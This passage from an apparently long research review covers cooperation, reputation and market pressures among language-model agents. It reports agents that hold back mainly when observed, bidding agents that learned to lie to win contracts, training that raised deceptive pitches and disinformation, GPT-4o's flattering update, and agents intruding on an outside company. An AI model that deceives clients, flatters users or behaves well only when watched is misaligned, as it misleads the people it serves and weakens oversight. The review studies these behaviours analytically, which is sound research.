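In theory, reputation can sustain full cooperation in these games just as the other arrangements can, but the models used it badly. They cheated known cheats 80 to 100 per cent of the time, as they should, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Cooperation fell when the models saw more of a partner's past. It also fell when future rounds were more likely, which should have given them a stronger reason to protect their reputations.

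*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from a weaker model. In its system, RepuNet, 20 copies of GPT-4o mini rated one another, gossiped, and decided whom to stay connected to. They cooperated 93 per cent of the time in the last five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The rate was 90 per cent without gossip, 46 per cent without ratings, and 9 per cent with neither. Cooperators formed tight clusters and cut off agents with bad reputations.

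One difference is that RepuNet's agents could use reputations to choose partners, while *CoopEval* assigned partners at random. Partner choice can work without a shared rule about justified refusals. But Ren and colleagues also gave some agents an initial preference for the common good, and they prompted every agent to form ratings and decide about connections. Their experiment therefore shows that reputation can sustain cooperation when some agents already favour it, but not that reputation creates cooperation among agents that all begin selfish. Lin and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which public reputations alone failed to do so with agents trained from scratch.

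The agents also received different information. In Zhu and colleagues' system, a witness reports what a donor did and judges it in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. When the researchers replaced these messages with a bare 1 or 0 whose meaning nobody had agreed on, cooperation fell sharply. Agreeing on the meaning helped, but several models still cooperated less than they had with full gossip. *CoopEval*'s records listed moves without judgments, so each model had to decide alone whether an earlier refusal had been fair. Hilbe and colleagues' models of private opinions suggest that cooperation would suffer in that situation.

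Gossip can be false. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that cheated everyone, praised each other and slandered the rest. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than this pair, because they checked what they heard against their own experience. A different weakness appeared in one of RepuNet's scenarios, where about 90 per cent of the gossip was positive. Positive gossip helps listeners decide whom to seek out but gives them little warning about cheats.

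### Errors and a bad start

Real agents misread messages and make mistakes. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) examined how well cooperation survives such errors. He used three styles of prompt to ask four models for repeated prisoner's dilemma strategies, 25 for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral). He then simulated populations of 12 in which attitudes that earned more were copied more often, until only one attitude remained.

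When the three attitudes started out equally common and there were no errors, cooperation was the most frequent winner for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Aggression won between 2 and 27 per cent of the time. When one move in ten was randomly reversed, aggression won more often in all 12. A reversed move can look like cheating, and strategies that answer cheating with cheating can then keep retaliating against each other.

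The worst case combined errors with a population in which eight of the 12 members started out aggressive. Aggression took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs. It would have done so in 67 per cent if attitude had made no difference, so cooperation had lost most of its advantage. This matches the biological models, in which rules that maintain cooperation often can't start it.

Asking a model to criticise and improve its strategies mostly helped the aggressive ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no errors, this revision raised the share of runs won by aggressive strategies from 2 to 23 per cent from an equal start, and from 12 to 59 per cent from an aggressive majority. A developer who uses the same technique to make agents more effective could unintentionally weaken cooperation between them.

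Zúñiga Bolívar told the models which attitude to take, so his results show which strategies survive but are little evidence of which ones the models would choose themselves. They also undermine simple rankings of AI companies by how cooperative their models are. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini produced the most cooperative populations, but its GPT-4o had come last in Vallinder and Hughes's test, and Google's two models differed greatly from each other. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which covers 38 games, also reports differences between makers and between generations. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, another research group found that newer models made outcomes worse in populations of hundreds of agents, so even the general tendency to cooperate may depend on population size or how strategies spread.

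### When nobody is watching

An agent that cooperates when games repeat or partners gossip may do so only because cheating would be punished. Jung and colleagues tried to separate this from restraint that doesn't depend on being observed. They had five small models play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with strangers. In half the rounds, they told the model that its move would go on a public record that future partners could see. In the other half, they told it that its move would be anonymous and unrecorded.

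The three reasoning models cooperated about 12 percentage points more often in public than in private, compared with about 4 points for the two chat models. The hypocrites in Ohtsuki and colleagues' model, who help in public and never in private, would have shown a far larger gap.

The reasoning models still seem to have cooperated often when their moves were private. When they knew nothing about the partner, they cooperated in 60 per cent of rounds, compared with 20 per cent for the chat models. A private move in a single round can't bring any later reward, so they had no incentive to cooperate. Their cooperation may be a habit learned from human text. It may also be that a sentence about anonymity has little effect on small models, in which case they would behave similarly in public and private.

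Secrecy did sometimes lead the reasoning models to cheat partners with the highest possible reputation more than partners one step below. Cheating is most profitable against a partner that is almost certain to cooperate.

The larger models in *CoopEval* showed almost no restraint in single games, where cheating also had no later consequences. Different instructions could explain this as easily as differences between the models. Restraint followed the incentive more clearly in Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models, because the same models gave when gossip could reach future partners and stopped when it couldn't. Owners could rely on such agents while records are good and the business relationship has a future, but would have less reason to do so in the last week of a contract.

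### Toward whom agents hold back

Agents in all these experiments show restraint toward other players, who can refuse them, retaliate or tell others. The experiments include nobody else who could be harmed. One of *CoopEval*'s games shows how much this leaves out. Two players each name a price between $2 and $5. If the prices match, both players receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower price, plus $2 for the player who named it and minus $2 for the other.

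Each player is tempted to name an amount just below the other's, and careful reasoning leads both down to $2. The benchmark counts it as full cooperation when both name $5. If the players were shops setting the price a customer paid, this cooperation would be price-fixing, and repetition, mediators and contracts would help sustain it. Noë and Hammerstein's snake, by contrast, got good service because the two birds failed to cooperate with each other.

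These experiments also include no humans, so they can't show whether AIs might restrain themselves toward one another but not toward people, as Hendrycks worries. Vallinder and Hughes consider societies that mix people and AI agents the most important thing to study next.

Agents have also cooperated outside laboratory games. In a 2026 OpenAI evaluation, many agents worked together, and some of them intruded on an outside company. The company was not one of their partners, so cooperation within the group did not protect it. But investigators also recorded refusals and restraint among the agents. Partner choice is unlikely to explain restraint toward an outsider, and safety training or habits learned from human text are more plausible causes. The evaluation was not designed to compare these causes, so it can't show which one led to the restraint or how often agents would show it.

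## Whether people and markets reward restraint or the appearance of it

Software agents in cooperation games can often look up each other's past moves. People who rate, buy or cancel AI products usually see much less of what a product has done, and sometimes only the text it produces. They may think a product behaves well when it only appears to. Even when they recognise good conduct, they may prefer something else, such as a lower price or a warmer tone.

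### A market that did not pay for accuracy

Pilgrim and colleagues tested what different ways of paying agents select for. Their simulated market had 20 agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable survivors.

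One version of the market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another accepted wrong answers but charged 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) an agent wrote. A neutral control involved no payments, and the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

| Market | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
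|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though payments there did not depend on accuracy. Language models do better at long sums when they write out the steps, so agents that used fewer tokens tended to be less accurate. The correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that wrote 160 lasted until the seventeenth. The surviving prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent.

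Accuracy also rose in the neutral control, where prompts were reworded without any selection, though with only ten runs this could be chance. Rewording may explain part of the rise to 94 per cent, but not the fall to 10 per cent, because if anything it raised accuracy. Scheming can't explain the results, since no agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback.

Wrong answers hurt only the buyer, so the experiment doesn't measure restraint toward anyone else. But it suggests how a market could remove restraint without anyone wanting that. Asking permission before using someone's files takes extra tokens, so agents that ask might lose buyers to agents that don't. The market could also favour restraint, if agents that are careful with sums are careful with other people's property too. Nobody has measured which is the case.

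The fines worked because the market caught every error. Suppose instead that a market charges for tokens and fines agents 500 units for each error that buyers notice. The careful agents write 283 more tokens per answer than the terse ones and make 84 fewer errors per 100 answers. They then owe less in total than the terse agents only if buyers notice more than about two thirds of errors.

### Training for customers, votes and attention

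In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed models' weights instead of their prompts. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles, with two versions of each. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people who chose between the versions. The researchers then trained the models on the versions that most of the audience preferred. A second method also trained them to predict the audience's comments.

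The table shows the results of the second method. A gain of 5.9 points means the audience preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 55.9 per cent of the time.

| Task and model | Gain with the audience | Texts with false or misleading claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
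| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The paper's abstract makes some of these trade-offs look steeper than they were. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced that sales increase raised misleading pitches by 5.7 per cent. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

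Some of the changes are also tiny. Llama's 14 per cent rise is about three more misleading pitches among 1,024. Qwen's social media posts are much stronger evidence, because false posts rose from about 17 to 49 per 1,024. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies, misleading pitches and populist rhetoric still increased, but election disinformation on average did not.

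One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. The audience saw only the pitches, so it could not tell that this was invented. In a test, real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). Fewer than 3 per cent of its pitches were misleading, so most of that preference was probably for something else, such as livelier writing. Deception may therefore have increased because it was linked to a style that people liked, much as accuracy fell because it was linked to length.

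### Bids that the client could not check

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents compete for contracts. In one of its 50 scenarios, a client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders write. Afterwards, an agent reviews why it won or lost and rewrites its own instructions.

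Six models did this without any instruction or permission to lie. On average, they won 6 per cent of contracts before the revision and 37 per cent after it. The share of their turns that contained a lie rose from 48 to 63 per cent. The share of sessions with at least one lie rose only from 88 to 94 per cent, so competition strengthened the models' existing habit of overstating their abilities. Because wins rose far more than lies did, the models had probably also become more persuasive in other ways.

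In a smaller test with ten scenarios, the researchers advised some agents not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation. With this advice, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract, but about 40 per cent of its turns still contained a lie. The warning was empty because the client never found out whether the winner could deliver. Two human experts who read 50 of the transcripts chose the same winner as GPT-4o 96 per cent of the time, so human clients would probably have hired much the same bidders.

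### Flattery withdrawn, a favourite restored

Something similar happened with a real product on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that OpenAI said this had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

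Some testers thought the updated GPT-4o seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it after users responded well in comparison tests, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Users then complained, and the company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. People may rate a single flattering reply highly but object once they notice that every reply is flattering. Many users noticed within days because the flattery was blatant, but subtler flattery might have lasted much longer.

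OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but paying customers asked for the old model and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these customers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. Their protest fits Cowen's comparison of consumers to mates, who choose whatever appeals to them. It doesn't show that they wanted flattery, because they weren't asking for the flattering update that OpenAI had withdrawn in April.

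The model's style worked as self-protection by helping to keep the model in service for about six more months. But OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

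### Choosing between a person and an AI

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 people. In each round, a selector received 10 points and could keep them or give them to one of two candidates, who could first send a message to persuade the selector. The gift tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate returned as much as they liked. Some candidates were people and others were AI agents running on GPT-4o. The AI agents returned about 19 points on average and the people about 11.

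When selectors didn't know which candidates were AI, they chose people in 45 per cent of rounds and AI in 41 per cent. They gave the less generous human candidates credit for the AI's generosity. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, the same researchers report that by the last round, selectors expected almost 14 points from human candidates and got fewer than 10.

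Labels changed this over the course of the game. In the first two rounds with labels, selectors chose people 53 per cent of the time and AI 36 per cent, but in the second half they chose AI 54 per cent of the time and people 39 per cent. So people can learn to reward a partner that treats them well if they can tell who treated them well. But the AI agents were generous from the start and could not learn during the game, so the experiment doesn't show that being chosen makes AI more generous. Human candidates could learn, and in the ten-round game they responded to competition with labels by returning less.

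A label can also lead people to penalise AI however it behaves. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. The researchers labelled some of them as AI, although every player was human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18 per cent less, and the gap barely changed over ten rounds. Most of the gap came from getting worse terms rather than from being excluded. If people penalise all AI systems equally, well-behaved systems gain no advantage over the rest.

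Other studies conflict on whether people are stricter with AI. Participants in *When Trust Collides* (2025) cooperated more with partners they believed to be human, and were more willing to restore trust in them. But in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025), people playing a repeated trust game invested more in an AI partner than in a human one and were more willing to continue after a loss. An AI that cheated such people would keep more partners than a human who did the same.

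Warmth can attract people whether or not it is sincere. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (2022) found that people's preferences among artificial teammates depended on both how warm the teammates seemed and how well they played. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a language model and a human operator followed the same romance-scam script with 22 participants, who trusted the model more. Twenty of them could identify the AI, but only after being told that one partner was an AI.

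### How accurately people and monitors judge conduct

These experiments allow some rough estimates of how well people and monitoring programs recognise good conduct.

| Who or what judged | Available information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing among human candidates (Jiang and colleagues) | Messages and earlier results | Best option in 68% of rounds |
| People choosing among human and unlabelled AI candidates (Jiang and colleagues) | Messages and earlier results | Best option in 57% of rounds |
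| GPT-4o checking sales pitches (El and Zou) | The pitch and the product description | Caught 8 of 10 misleading pitches and cleared all 10 honest ones |
| GPT-4o checking posts for unsafe encouragement (El and Zou) | The post and the news article | Caught 6 of 10 harmful posts and cleared all 10 harmless ones |
| GPT-4o auditing bids (Ying and colleagues) | The bid and the bidder's true abilities | 0.92 out of 1 on a score that counts missed lies and false alarms |

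Selectors did badly even though they had a useful clue in the length of the messages. If they had always chosen the candidate with the longer message, they would have picked the best option in 76 per cent of rounds with unlabelled AI. But that rule would stop working once less generous candidates learned to write longer messages.

In Lo and Zhao's worked example, selection favoured no helpfulness when people directed their help accurately less than 78 per cent of the time. The figures in the table measure different things, so none can be used as an estimate of that accuracy. But they suggest that people who rely on impressions may fall below such a threshold, while monitors that can compare claims with the facts may exceed it. El and Zou's two checks used only 20 texts each, and restraint is harder to check than a product claim.

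### Making good conduct pay

Audits could make honesty more profitable than lying in a market like Ying and colleagues' without catching every lie. Suppose a contract is worth 100 units, and honest bidders win 20 per cent of contracts while liars win 40 per cent. A liar who is caught loses the contract and pays a fine of 100. Honest bidders earn 20 units per bid on average, while liars earn 40 minus 80 times the chance of getting caught. Honesty is therefore more profitable if the chance of getting caught is above one in four. Auditors who recognise eight in ten lies would have to check about 31 per cent of contracts.

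Better tests may matter more than stricter selection. In one set of Eicher's simulations, selecting more strictly by the same test hardly changed the final share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed around 20 per cent. Making the test a better guide to real value cut that share from 35 per cent to zero. Buyers would therefore not get more honest AI by responding more strongly to the same misleading impressions.

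Companies that supply models can also refuse some uses. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on election material through OpenAI's service, the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable barrier to training models for sales or social media engagement.

Buyers have reason to pay for reliability, because an agent's mistakes cost them money. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the April update shows that complaints can change a product. But in both cases, the people who respond are the ones the system serves badly. None of these experiments offered buyers a choice between an agent that served them well in a way that harmed a stranger and one that served them slightly less well without harming the stranger.
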